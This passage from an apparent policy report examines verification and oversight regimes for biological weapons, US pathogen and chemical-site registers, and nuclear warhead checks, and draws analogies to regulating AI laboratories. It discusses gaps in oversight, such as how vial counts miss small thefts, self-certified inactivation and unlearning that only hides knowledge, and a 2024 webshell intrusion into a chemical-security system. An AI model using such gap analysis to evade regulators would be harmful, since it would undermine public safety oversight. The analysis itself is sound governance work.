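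The other forms cover disease outbreaks, publication of research, national laws, vaccine factories and past weapons or defence programmes. Under the last heading, Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. The Soviet government had filed the yearly forms since 1987 and listed military laboratories on them while running the largest germ-weapons programme in history, so a government can evidently declare a laboratory without being truthful about the work done there.

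The forms have never had the legal force of a Part VI declaration. Daniel Feakes, the support unit's chief, told member states that the forms "are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" in a briefing transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) notes broad agreement that the forms are not detailed enough to show whether a state is complying.

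### Who files, and who reads

States filed 106 sets of forms in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 had filed for that year, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit expected a new record. That left 81 members without a current report. Members face no penalty for not filing, and as of August 2025, 35 had never filed, down from 62 in 2020.

Some reports are probably missing because governments lack staff. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit surveyed about 60 of the officials who prepare the forms, and 42 per cent had been doing it for only one or two years. Many national officials also told the unit that they have no legal power to demand information from other ministries or laboratories. When a laboratory is missing from a form, other states can't easily tell whether the government is hiding it or the official has never heard of it.

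A government can publish its forms or restrict them to other member states. Of the forms filed by mid-August 2025, 35 per cent were public and the rest restricted. Fewer than one member in five had published that year's forms by then. Rival governments that belong to the treaty can read the restricted forms, as they can with chemical declarations.

But in the same survey, only 7 per cent of the officials said they regularly looked at other states' forms, while 30 per cent hardly ever did and 29 per cent never did. The survey covered the people who fill in the forms, and intelligence analysts may read them more closely. Even so, restricting a form shuts out academics and journalists who might study it, while every rival can still read it with a password. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list restricted access among the system's main weaknesses, along with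 low participation, doubts about accuracy and a lack of analysis.

### Why the protocol failed in 2001

From 1995 to 2001 the member states negotiated a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty that would have created an inspectorate. The chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a draft in early 2001. It would have required states to declare defence programmes, maximum-containment laboratories and certain production plants. Small teams would have visited randomly chosen declared sites with advance notice, and the host would have controlled access. A state could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious site, declared or not, but the new organisation's executive council would have had to approve it.

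On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft and that further changes to the text would not help. He said that the draft would do little to deter cheats and would "put national security and confidential business information at risk".

The national security worry was that describing a country's defences also reveals its weaknesses. A visitor who learned which germs the laboratories were working on, and which of those still had no vaccine, could tell an enemy what to use. Supporters of the protocol replied that the draft let hosts withhold such details, and that the United States already named its main defence laboratories on its yearly forms.

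Drug companies feared, with some reason, that visits would expose their trade secrets. In biotechnology the secret may be the microbe itself, and a visitor who took a few cells could grow more. A visitor to a chemical plant would have to steal much more to do the same damage. Britain and several other countries had held practice visits, some at commercial sites, and concluded that companies could protect their secrets by controlling access. Supporters added that chemical inspectors had been visiting industrial plants since 1997 without ruining any company.

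Mahley's complaint that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats was harder to answer. A government with a secret weapons laboratory would leave it off the declaration, so visits to declared sites wouldn't find it. Staff at a declared site could also sterilise the equipment before the visitors arrived. The visits would therefore burden honest states without stopping the cheating.

The best evidence to the contrary came from Iraq. In 1995 UN inspectors established that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the food used to grow bacteria in laboratories, than its hospitals could have used. When confronted with the import figures, Iraq admitted that it had made germ-warfare agents. Inspectors can therefore sometimes detect an undeclared biological programme by following supplies instead of looking for germs. But these inspectors had powers imposed on Iraq after its defeat in war, which went far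 beyond anything in the draft protocol.

Some critics thought the draft too weak for that reason. For *House of Cards* (2001), the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, consulted experts from industry and research, who thought that inspections could be useful but wanted larger teams and longer visits than the draft allowed. Supporters of the protocol, including Barbara Hatch Rosenberg of the Federation of American Scientists, replied that American negotiators had worked to weaken the visits they now dismissed as ineffective.

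The American objections were consistent with each other, since a visit can be too weak to catch a cheat and still expose an honest company's secrets. They would have been more persuasive if the United States had proposed a stronger inspection system, but its proposals that autumn relied mostly on national laws and voluntary measures. In December 2001 it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. The group worked by consensus, so the other states could not adopt the protocol without the United States. According to Fluegel, discussion of verification has largely stagnated since.

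### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

On 4 September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's announcement, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed in the New York Times that American agencies had been running secret biological defence projects. The government confirmed the work and said it complied with the treaty.

In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb to see how well the original would work. The copy had no fuse, and the testers filled it with harmless material. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency set up a small production plant in the Nevada desert with commercially available equipment and grew harmless bacteria there. It wanted to know how easily a terrorist group or hostile state could do the same, and whether anyone would notice. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified form of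 anthrax that Russian scientists had reported making, so it could test whether the vaccine given to American soldiers would protect them. The plan was still awaiting final approval when the story appeared.

The United States had not reported any of the three on its yearly forms. Since the forms are a political commitment, the omission did not by itself break the treaty. But other governments had no way to know that the US account of its defence programme was incomplete.

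Government lawyers defended the projects by arguing that the treaty permits protective work and that a country can't protect itself against a threat it doesn't understand. This is a reasonable defence of Jefferson, provided that the laboratory made no more of the modified germ than the vaccine test needed. It is also a reasonable defence of Bacchus, whose product was harmless, though a similar plant in another country would have looked alarming.

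Clear Vision is a more difficult case because the second paragraph of Article I bans weapons designed for hostile use, with no protective exception. Officials who thought the project lawful could say that the CIA had designed its copy for testing, and that a bomb without a fuse is not a weapon. Critics answered that the CIA had copied a Soviet design whose purpose was plainly hostile, and that an exception for copies would allow any state to develop a weapon and call it a test. Clinton administration officials had disagreed about this at the time. The critics seem to have the better reading of the text, although the treaty has no court or inspectorate to settle the matter.

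Critics also asked how Washington would have reacted if it had discovered Iraq secretly building a germ bomb and a germ factory, and Iraq had said the work was defensive. Washington would not have taken Iraq's word for it. Some of the American officials involved had worried that other countries would mistake the projects for a revived weapons programme. Elisa Harris, who had handled biological weapons policy on Clinton's National Security Council staff, argued in the same newspaper two days later that such research should not be hidden.

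Withholding the findings was justified, because if the vaccine had failed in the Jefferson tests, an attacker could have learned from the published result which germ to use. But the US government could still have declared that the project existed, where it would take place and what it was for. The other members would then have heard about it from the government first, and a later leak would have confirmed the declaration.

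The New York Times also reported that the need to keep such projects secret had been a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. The draft would probably have opened the Ohio laboratory chosen for the Jefferson work to visits. The delegations that argued with Mahley in July about national security in general terms did not know that he was protecting specific facilities.

### Smallpox in two repositories and a cardboard box

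The oversight of smallpox virus stocks shows how a more open arrangement works and where it can fail. After the world eradicated the disease, which the World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed in 1980, the WHO persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples of the virus or hand them over. Since 1984 the only two authorised repositories have been the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and a Russian institute that moved its collection from Moscow to the Vector laboratory near Novosibirsk in 1994.

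Few things a laboratory could keep are more dangerous than smallpox, yet the locations of the two sites that hold the virus are public. For decades the holders have relied on locks and guards rather than on keeping the locations secret. WHO teams inspect both sites, usually every two years, and the WHO publishes their reports. A committee of scientists reviews proposals for research on the live virus. The inspections concentrate on safety and security, so they give only indirect evidence about intentions, but outsiders know far more about these holdings than about most biological defence work.

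On 1 July 2014, scientists clearing out a US Food and Drug Administration laboratory's cold room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found a box of old glass vials. Six of the vials were labelled as smallpox and seemed to date from the 1950s. Officials took them to Atlanta, where tests found live virus in two. Staff there destroyed the vials the following February while WHO representatives watched.

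No declaration or entry in the US register of dangerous pathogens covered the box, and the WHO did not know about it, because nobody who filled in the paperwork knew it was there. The laboratory had passed from the National Institutes of Health to the Food and Drug Administration in 1972, along with the contents of the cold room. Nobody had deliberately concealed the box, and the published inspection reports on Atlanta and Novosibirsk could have been right in every detail without revealing it.

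Searching storerooms is the only kind of verification that would have found this virus. An AI company could lose track of a model in the same way, on a backup disk that nobody has looked at since a team moved offices. The company could then sign an inaccurate inventory in good faith.

### The working group and the AI proposal

In 2022, after two decades of stalemate, the treaty's members set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening it, including measures on compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus and must report to a review conference in 2027. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the chairman said delegations had formally accepted about 70 per cent of the draft report by February 2026. By the end of the August session, they had agreed on 93.5 per cent of it, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth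 Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

The group is further from verification than that figure suggests. The draft proposes that the 2027 conference establish another working group to discuss compliance and verification, but it does not create an inspectorate or require any visits. In August delegations settled the section on the yearly forms and almost all the wording on what the future group might discuss, but they still disagree about the legal force and scope of any measures. In February the United States wanted to confine verification to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them. Many other delegations wanted it to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include the duty to share technology for peaceful uses.

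The unsettled 6.5 per cent also includes some of the oldest disputes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out export controls on biological materials and technology, which some states regard as a security measure and others as an obstacle to development. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States held out on several points in August. The agreed passages remain provisional until delegations accept the whole report. Russian objections over the role of observers have also reduced the treaty's annual meetings since 2022 to little more than scheduling the next year's talks, according to CBW Events (2025).

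The group has one session left, which UNODA lists for 7–11 December 2026 in Geneva. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". The proposal was unexpected from the United States, which had stopped the protocol. Russia called the idea "brilliant", but the White House published no plan.

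The United States submitted no working paper, and the nearest thing to an explanation came at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The American flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised the event as a discussion of AI and the treaty. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by a specialist who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, describes what was said. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their yearly forms, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures" but did not explain how, and he did not mention AI when he returned to verification in his last paragraph.

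Some of DiNanno's suggestions could be useful. Software could read every form in every language, which hardly any of the surveyed officials do, and point out where a government's form contradicts the previous year's. It could not supply quantities that the forms don't ask for, and without other evidence it could not find a laboratory that a government had left out. CBW Events' daily reports for August 2026 record American interventions on legally binding measures, funding and the choice of scientific experts, but none on AI verification.

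## US registers of dangerous pathogens and chemical sites

An American laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria must tell the federal government which rooms it will use, what the work is for and who will do it, and inspectors visit before the bacteria arrive. The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't require these controls. Congress created them in response to two crimes. In 1995 a microbiologist lied about his reasons for buying three vials of plague bacteria, and the next year Congress passed a law to control transfers of dangerous pathogens. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people, and in 2002 Congress extended the controls to laboratories that keep or use such pathogens without transferring them. The same law barred federal agencies from telling the public which laboratories hold which pathogens.

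Two agencies run the resulting Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) covers germs that infect people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, covers animal and plant diseases. A "select agent" is a germ or toxin on the programme's list, which currently has 63 entries according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us* page. The United States also kept a confidential register of sites with dangerous chemicals. The register's legal authority lapsed in 2023, and six months later an intruder broke into the computer system that held its files.

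### Registering, vetting and inspecting

A laboratory's application to the Federal Select Agent Program lists the premises, the agents, the people who will have access and the work they will do. Inspectors check the application on site before the programme issues a certificate, which lasts at most three years. A laboratory that later wants to add a room or change its experiments usually needs approval. The programme reported approving 960 amendments in 2024, more than half of which changed the description of the work. The overseer therefore learns of a change of purpose when it happens, whereas a government reports on its biological defence programme to other states once a year at most.

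A few experiments need separate permission, such as making a germ resistant to a drug that doctors might use against it. The programme received two requests for this permission in 2024, both to produce engineered versions of botulinum toxin, and approved them. The nearest equivalent for an AI laboratory would be a duty to ask permission before removing a model's safeguards.

The FBI checks everyone who wants access against criminal, immigration and other records, and repeats the check every three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The FBI ruled out 18 applicants that year, most often because they were in the country unlawfully or had a serious conviction. The check can identify people the law excludes, but it can't reveal what a respectable scientist intends. The FBI eventually blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on an Army anthrax researcher with a long career in biological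 defence, who died before any trial.

The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024, when it had 230 registered organisations. That is a much higher rate than the OPCW's at Schedule 1 chemical facilities that year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the visits in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017). One or two inspectors may need only a day at a simple laboratory, while up to ten may spend a couple of weeks at a complex one. Inspectors review security plans and training records, interview staff and count vials. In February 2017 the programme decided to make all its mid-term inspections unannounced.

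Several experts told GAO that counting vials does little to prevent theft. A thief could take a tiny amount from a vial without changing the count, then grow more. Counting copies of an AI model has the same weakness.

The programme must also approve shipments in advance, and the recipient must be a registered organisation. It approved 231 transfers in 2024. In 75 of them the sender was unregistered, because the material came from abroad or because a laboratory had found a select agent in a sample sent for diagnosis. The law exempts diagnostic laboratories from registration if they report any select agents they find and then destroy or transfer them. Exempt and registered laboratories filed 1,484 such reports that year.

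These reports give the programme some evidence about dangerous material outside its register, but only from people who have realised what they have. The smallpox vials found in Bethesda in 2014 had gone unreported because their holders had not realised what they had. An online summary of a federal notice, *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, mentions at least 100 discoveries of select agents at unregistered facilities since 2003. The register has therefore been incomplete despite compulsory registration and regular inspections.

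### What the law keeps from the public

The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, section 262a(h) of title 42, bars federal agencies from disclosing certain records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents. The agencies must withhold registration and transfer papers, and anything derived from them that "discloses the identity or location of a specific registered person", which can be a university, a company or a government body. They must also withhold the national database, details of a site's security, and every notice of a theft, loss or release.

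The rule is looser for inspection reports. An agency may withhold the parts that identify a laboratory or the agents it keeps only if it decides that publishing them would endanger public health or safety. No such test applies to accident notices, which officials must refuse to release even if everyone already knows where the laboratory is and what it keeps. This seems the wrong way round, since neighbours have most reason to ask about accidents.

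The rule still allows agencies to publish statistics and general security policies. They can't use it to withhold information from Congress, or from anyone entitled to that information under another federal law or a treaty. After a theft, loss or release at a federal laboratory, the health secretary must tell two congressional committees within 72 hours of receiving the report, and must name the laboratory. The restriction applies only to federal agencies, so a private university can announce that it works with anthrax.

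Officials keep the details from the public but share many of them within government. The FBI learns of losses and security problems, and state health officials receive some information. The public, including people who live near a laboratory, sees only national totals.

### Totals without names

The programme began publishing those totals in June 2016, in its first annual report (CDC, 2016). That report covered 2015 and recorded 199 incidents in which workers might have been exposed to an agent, according to SEJ's *First Ever Biosafety Report Details 199 Mishaps With Toxic Agents*. The newest edition listed in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* covers 2024 and came out on 10 September 2025.

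Outsiders can at least follow the trends. *Balancing Security and Transparency for Research Involving Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (Edwin, 2020), a presentation by the official who then led CDC's side of the programme, gives figures for 2018 in the same categories as the 2024 report.

| | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 253 | 230 |
| People approved for access | 8,434 | 8,902 |
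| People refused access | 24 | 18 |
| Inspections | 206 | 196 |
| Reported losses | 8 | 9 |
| Incidents that exposed workers | 185 | 231 |
| Reported thefts | 0 | 0 |

More people now have access at fewer organisations. Exposures have risen, which could be a concern. The 2024 report breaks down the wider category of releases, which also includes incidents with little or no risk to workers. Of the 273 releases that year, 190 happened at unregistered laboratories, where staff may handle a patient's sample before they know what is in it. These laboratories also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment, and nobody fell ill.

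A "loss" is a failure to account for material. One organisation found its missing agent in 2024, and the Federal Select Agent Program attributes the other eight losses to poor record-keeping, such as using up a vial without updating the inventory. That explanation is probably right for most of the eight. But readers can't check any of the explanations, or find out whether the nine losses came from nine organisations or a single careless one. The report mentions a former employee "associated with a loss" but gives no further details.

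The totals are more useful for judging the inspectors. CDC missed its 30-day target for sending out inspection reports in about 27 per cent of cases in 2016, and one report took 224 working days. From 2022 to 2024 the whole programme met the target every time. In 2025 the share of reports sent on time fell to 88 per cent of 164, according to a later summary from the Federal Select Agent Program, mostly because a lapse in government funding limited operations for 43 days that autumn. Publishing these figures put no laboratory at risk, and they show that even a well-established overseer can slow down when its funding lapses.

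### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, supplied other laboratories with dead anthrax for research and for testing detectors. Its staff killed the spores with radiation, then tried to grow a sample from each batch to check that none had survived. In May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in material that Dugway had sent out as dead. The Defense Department then discovered that Dugway had mistakenly shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories around the world over 12 years. Nobody became infected, but according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Up in Arms*, some recipients had sent the samples on to other places, believing them safe.

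Dugway was a registered laboratory under regular inspection, but the rules treated dead anthrax as harmless, so a laboratory could send it without transfer approval to an unregistered recipient. Whether a shipment needed outside oversight therefore depended on Dugway's own test that the anthrax was dead, which was unreliable. Programme officials told GAO that laboratories were responsible for validating their own procedures. Some experts GAO consulted thought that inspectors' lack of attention to those procedures may have contributed to the accidents of 2014 and 2015.

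Other laboratories made the same kind of mistake. A private one repeatedly sent a toxic form of ricin to a federal training centre from 2011, and the Department of Homeland Security noticed only in November 2016. HSToday quotes GAO's finding that nobody knew how many incidents between 2003 and 2015 involved germs that had not been fully killed. GAO's earlier audit, *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), recommended changing the reporting forms and giving laboratories better guidance on killing germs. New rules in January 2017 required laboratories to validate their methods.

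An AI regulator could leave a similar gap. Suppose a developer tries to remove a model's knowledge of nerve agents through training, runs its own test and reclassifies the model as safe. If the regulator then stops tracking the model, but the training only hid the knowledge, dangerous copies could spread for years without anyone breaking the rules.

The Army's investigation blamed senior managers at Dugway for allowing a "culture of complacency", the Center for Public Integrity reports. Inspectors also found anthrax outside the primary containment area there, and the Army secretary froze work at the Defense Department laboratories that produced and shipped select agents, according to The Scientist's *DoD Under Investigation for Pathogen Handling Mistakes*. Regulators can impose fines of up to $500,000, but the Center for Public Integrity counted only one they had imposed for a shipment of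 this kind, $150,000 on a private laboratory in 2004.

### What reporters found

Before the annual reports existed, the public learned about accidents mainly from the press. *Hundreds of Bioterror Lab Mishaps Cloaked in Secrecy* (Young, 2014), a USA Today investigation, used government reports the newspaper had obtained. Laboratories had told regulators about more than 1,100 incidents from 2008 to 2012, according to a repost of the story on barfblog. More than half were serious enough for workers to receive a medical evaluation or treatment. Investigators confirmed that workers had been infected or fallen sick in five incidents, and all of those workers recovered.

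The programme says that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died and no member of the public has fallen ill because of work with these agents. Both statements are consistent with Young's findings, but neither covers workers who fell ill and recovered. The programme also says in its 2024 report that regulated laboratories have caused no animal disease outbreaks. That claim holds only if a single infected cow doesn't count as an outbreak, because Young describes a cow in a disease-free herd that became infected next to a facility studying brucellosis, after the facility had broken federal rules. Regulators suspended the research and ordered a fine of $425,000.

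In 2016 USA Today reported that CDC's own laboratories were among the offenders. Regulators had secretly taken enforcement action against them six times for "serious or repeated violations", according to a summary in The Washington Times (2016). In one case they had suspended a laboratory's permit. USA Today got the documents by winning a freedom-of-information appeal, according to an item on a Rutgers University news site, so officials had evidently first withheld more than the law required.

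Confidential oversight partly worked in these cases, because inspectors found the violations and penalised their own agency's laboratories. But the secrecy meant that CDC did not have to explain itself publicly, even while its inspectors were judging other laboratories. Richard Ebright, a biosafety specialist at Rutgers, told the newspaper that there was "no security rationale" for hiding the names of suspended laboratories.

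### Inspectors who belong to the same agency

The auditors were troubled that CDC and APHIS both own laboratories that work with select agents and employ the inspectors who check such laboratories. In 2003 CDC had moved its inspectors to an office with no registered laboratories of its own. The agencies signed an agreement in 2012 that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and in March 2015 they added that CDC would lead inspections of the Agriculture Department's.

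APHIS nevertheless led at least three inspections of Agriculture Department laboratories that year. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change to the agreement. The mistake may have done no harm, but the programme had no procedure for catching it. Auditors with access to the files found it, but an outsider could not have detected it from the yearly totals.

An earlier audit, by GAO in 2008, examined the physical security of five laboratories and found that two lacked key controls, although CDC had approved both. The other three had all or nearly all of the controls, but only because the agencies that owned or controlled them had imposed extra requirements. A laboratory could therefore meet the programme's rules and still have weaker physical security than its peers.

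Keeping the inspectors inside the two agencies has some advantages. They can ask in-house scientists about unfamiliar equipment, and CDC's location helped it respond quickly when the Dugway shipments were discovered. Britain instead has an independent health and safety agency that oversees laboratories working with pathogens. Several experts who advised the American auditors thought that an agency could not be fully independent while regulating itself, and the three misassigned inspections support that view.

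### The security reply and the reforms

The programme defends its secrecy as a precaution against theft and terrorism. Edwin told a federal advisory board in January 2020 that the programme generally withholds the names of laboratory staff, the places where each agent is stored, and the site-specific parts of forms and inspection reports. It tries to publish as much as it can in totals that nobody can trace to one laboratory. He described this as a constant balance between openness and the security problems that more detail might cause.

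This argument is convincing for storerooms and security plans, and naming a laboratory while its locks are faulty would be foolish. It is less convincing for a laboratory that has corrected its faults, particularly one that belongs to a famous public agency. The programme could publish such names after a delay, without identifying the agent or the weakness. Publication would still embarrass the laboratory, but that harm is different from theft and is sometimes useful.

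No registered laboratory has had a confirmed theft since 2003. That is evidence in the programme's favour, although nobody can tell how much of the record is due to secrecy and how much to locks, vetting or how few people try to steal. Counting vials could also miss a small theft.

The audit led to reforms, and GAO now lists all 11 of its recommendations as implemented. Since December 2017 the two agencies have had a joint procedure for inspecting each other's laboratories, and they verify before and after each visit that the right agency is in charge. An outside review completed in March 2019 made eight more recommendations on independence. The programme also began scheduling inspections based on each laboratory's size, agents and past violations.

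The inspectors still work for CDC and APHIS, however, and the secrecy rule is still in force. When the auditors asked the programme to decide what more it could share with registered laboratories, it chose common violations, equipment failures and good practice. Laboratory managers can use this information to avoid other people's mistakes, but neighbours can't learn anything from it about the laboratory near them.

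### The register of chemical sites

The second register belonged to the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a programme the Department of Homeland Security introduced in 2007. The department worried that terrorists might steal chemicals to make a bomb or poison, or attack a site and release a toxic cloud. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the department, later ran the programme.

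A site that held a listed chemical above a set amount or concentration had to complete an online survey called a Top-Screen. The government used the answers to decide whether the site was high-risk and, if so, put it in one of four tiers. Higher-risk tiers had stricter security requirements, and tier 1 was for the highest risk. A site outside the tiers had no further duties unless its holdings changed. More than 3,000 sites were in the tiers when the programme lapsed.

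High-risk sites then filed an assessment of their weaknesses and a plan to address them with fences, alarms, locks and computer security. Inspectors compared the plan with the site. Operators also submitted the names of people with access to sensitive areas so the government could check them for links to terrorism.

The law put these documents in a protected class called Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information. Only people with training and a need to know could see them, and local police and firefighters could qualify. The public could not obtain them through a freedom-of-information request. The secrecy mainly concealed a site's weaknesses, because other laws already required many companies to report their hazardous chemicals to state and local officials, and residents could usually ask for those reports.

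State and federal records did not always agree. In April 2013 a fire and explosion at a fertiliser company in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The company had told state officials that it held 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, far above the amount that required it to file a Top-Screen with the federal anti-terrorism programme, but it had never filed one. The programme did not cover fire safety, so a filing might not have prevented the disaster. Even so, an official who compared the two registers would have found the missing site. Such a comparison takes little effort and can reveal incomplete declarations, but it requires a second record that the company filled in for a different reason.

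The programme's authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. CISA lost the power to require new filings, enforce security plans or vet staff. Congress had not restored the programme by mid-2025.

### The intrusion of January 2024

The files stayed on CISA's system after its authority to collect them ended. From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder had access to a device connected to the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which companies had used to submit their documents. The device was an Ivanti Connect Secure appliance, which lets people reach an internal network from outside. On 19 January, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same product.

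The intruder installed a webshell, a small program that lets an attacker run commands on a machine remotely, and used it several times over two days. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, staff noticed the activity on 26 January and immediately took the system offline.

The files that the intruder might have reached would have been valuable to someone planning an attack. Top-Screens gave each site's name and address, the amount of each listed chemical and how the site stored it. The vulnerability assessments showed where security features were, and the security plans described barriers and alarms. The system also held names, dates of birth and sometimes passport numbers from the terrorism checks. In a letter to individuals, CISA (2024) wrote that the intruder might also have reached the accounts of people authorised to see the protected information.

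Investigators found no evidence that the intruder took any data or got beyond the Ivanti device. The files were encrypted, and the device gave no access to the keys. CISA still treated the files as potentially exposed, and the number of people and organisations at risk made the breach a "major incident" under federal law. Theft could have gone undetected, but because of the encryption, the intruder probably left with little or nothing readable. The investigators all worked for CISA or its parent department, so outsiders are relying on the overseer's account of its own breach.

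Recorded Future News reported the attack in March, and CISA then confirmed that it had taken two systems offline, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. CISA (2024) sent its letter to the chemical companies on 20 June, nearly five months after the intrusion, though a company would have wanted to know sooner that an outsider might have its alarm layout.

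CISA could not directly warn the people who had gone through the terrorism checks because it had never collected their addresses, so it asked their employers to pass on the warning. Holding less personal data had also reduced what an intruder could steal.

### Why a register attracts intruders

In 2001, investigators of the anthrax letters had no complete list of American laboratories that held the bacteria, because the 1996 law covered only laboratories that transferred them. The government now has such a list. Besides helping investigators, it lets programme staff contact laboratories before a hurricane, for example, to make sure they have secured their agents. Overseeing 230 organisations without a list seems unworkable.

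But the list would also help a thief, because the select agent database contains the names and locations of registered organisations, the agents they hold and the people with access. The Federal Select Agent Program describes the system as highly secure, but every registered organisation uses it to send updates and requests, so an attacker has many accounts to try. One of the programme's 14 notifications to the FBI in 2024 concerned a suspected phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files.

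The risk of holding the chemical files was especially hard to justify after July 2023, when CISA could no longer enforce the sites' security plans. While the programme was running, that risk had to be weighed against inspections and better security at thousands of sites. Afterwards, the files protected hardly anyone, but an intruder could still have used them. Congress could have required the agency to move them offline or delete them when the authority expired. If Congress had soon revived the programme, deletion would have forced companies to file everything again, but disconnecting the system would have caused little disruption.

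The overseer also doesn't need to keep every document it has a right to read. A security plan is most useful to an inspector at the site, who can check whether the alarm exists. If Brackwell, the invented AI company with three copies of a safeguards-off model, had to register them, the regulator could hold the number of copies, the two addresses and the test results. Brackwell could keep its server room plans on site and show them to inspectors there. Someone who broke into the regulator's computers would still learn which buildings to attack, but not how the alarms are laid out.

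## Nuclear checks that hide what is being checked

A thief who breaks into an overseer's computers can take only what is stored there. Nuclear engineers have spent decades looking for ways to let inspectors check a warhead without learning its design. An inspector from a rival power could use the design to work out how to defeat the weapon, and one from a country without nuclear weapons could learn more about how to build one. The nuclear techniques limit what inspectors can learn from what they examine, whereas managed access, as in a chemical challenge inspection, limits where they may look.

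Arms-control treaties have mostly avoided the difficulty so far. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that American and Russian agreements limit deployed weapons, which inspectors can track through the silos, submarines and bombers that carry them. Under a treaty on stored warheads, inspectors would face closed containers. The host country could put a dummy in one, dismantle the dummy in front of the inspectors and keep the real warhead.

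### A sealed box with two lights

The plutonium or uranium in a warhead gives off radiation that an instrument can use to tell a warhead from a dummy. The raw readings would also reveal design secrets, so engineers put the instrument behind an information barrier. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, defines this as technology and procedures that keep the host's classified information from the inspectors while helping them accurately assess what the host has declared. In the simplest version, a sealed box takes the measurement, analyses it and shows a green light for a pass or a red one for a fail.

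The host and the inspectors both have to trust the box. The host worries that it contains a hidden transmitter, or a memory chip that the inspectors could read later. The inspectors worry that someone has rigged the green light to come on no matter what is in the container. Engineers call the host's checks on the box "certification" and the inspectors' checks "authentication".

It is hard to satisfy both sides with the same box. The host will probably keep it between inspections, which gives the host's technicians time to tamper with it. Once the box has measured a real warhead, the host has good reason to stop the inspectors from taking it apart, because its memory may contain the secret readings.

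*Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation*, a Los Alamos paper, recommends keeping the instrument's design unclassified even when its data are secret, so that all parties can study the plans. They would still have to establish that the actual instrument matches those plans. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host supply the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspectors supply the program that runs on it. American government working groups studied these questions in 1999 and 2000, and *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* still describes assuring both sides at once as a challenge.

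The parties also have to agree on what counts as a pass. They can choose a few properties, called attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on this approach from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, which covered the presence of plutonium, its minimum mass and its mix of isotopes. Glaser and his co-authors point out that a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly how far it can cheat without failing. If the minimum were 2 kg and the warhead contained 4 kg, the host could remove nearly half the plutonium and still pass.

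The alternative is to compare the whole item with a template, which is a stored measurement of a genuine warhead. This method is harder to fool and needs little data. One American instrument, the Trusted Radiation Identification System, makes the comparison with only 16 numbers. But the template may be secret, so the parties have to protect it between inspections.

An AI regulator that saw only "pass" or "fail" from a laboratory's own testing software would have the same reason to doubt a pass.

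### Marbles, buckets and neutrons

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers invented these proofs for mathematical statements. Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with an example in which Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number, without telling him the number.

Suppose each bag contains 37 marbles. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts 5,849 marbles in both. He now has good reason to think the bags were equal. But he doesn't know that the buckets started with 5,812 marbles, so he can't work out that each bag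 held 37. If Alice had rigged one pair of buckets to disguise unequal bags, she would have succeeded only if that pair wasn't among the nine Bob picked, which is one chance in ten.

The same three researchers described a version for warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in *Nature* in 2014. They argue that an information barrier is vulnerable to tampering and snooping because it has to hide a sensitive measurement, and that it is safer never to make the measurement.

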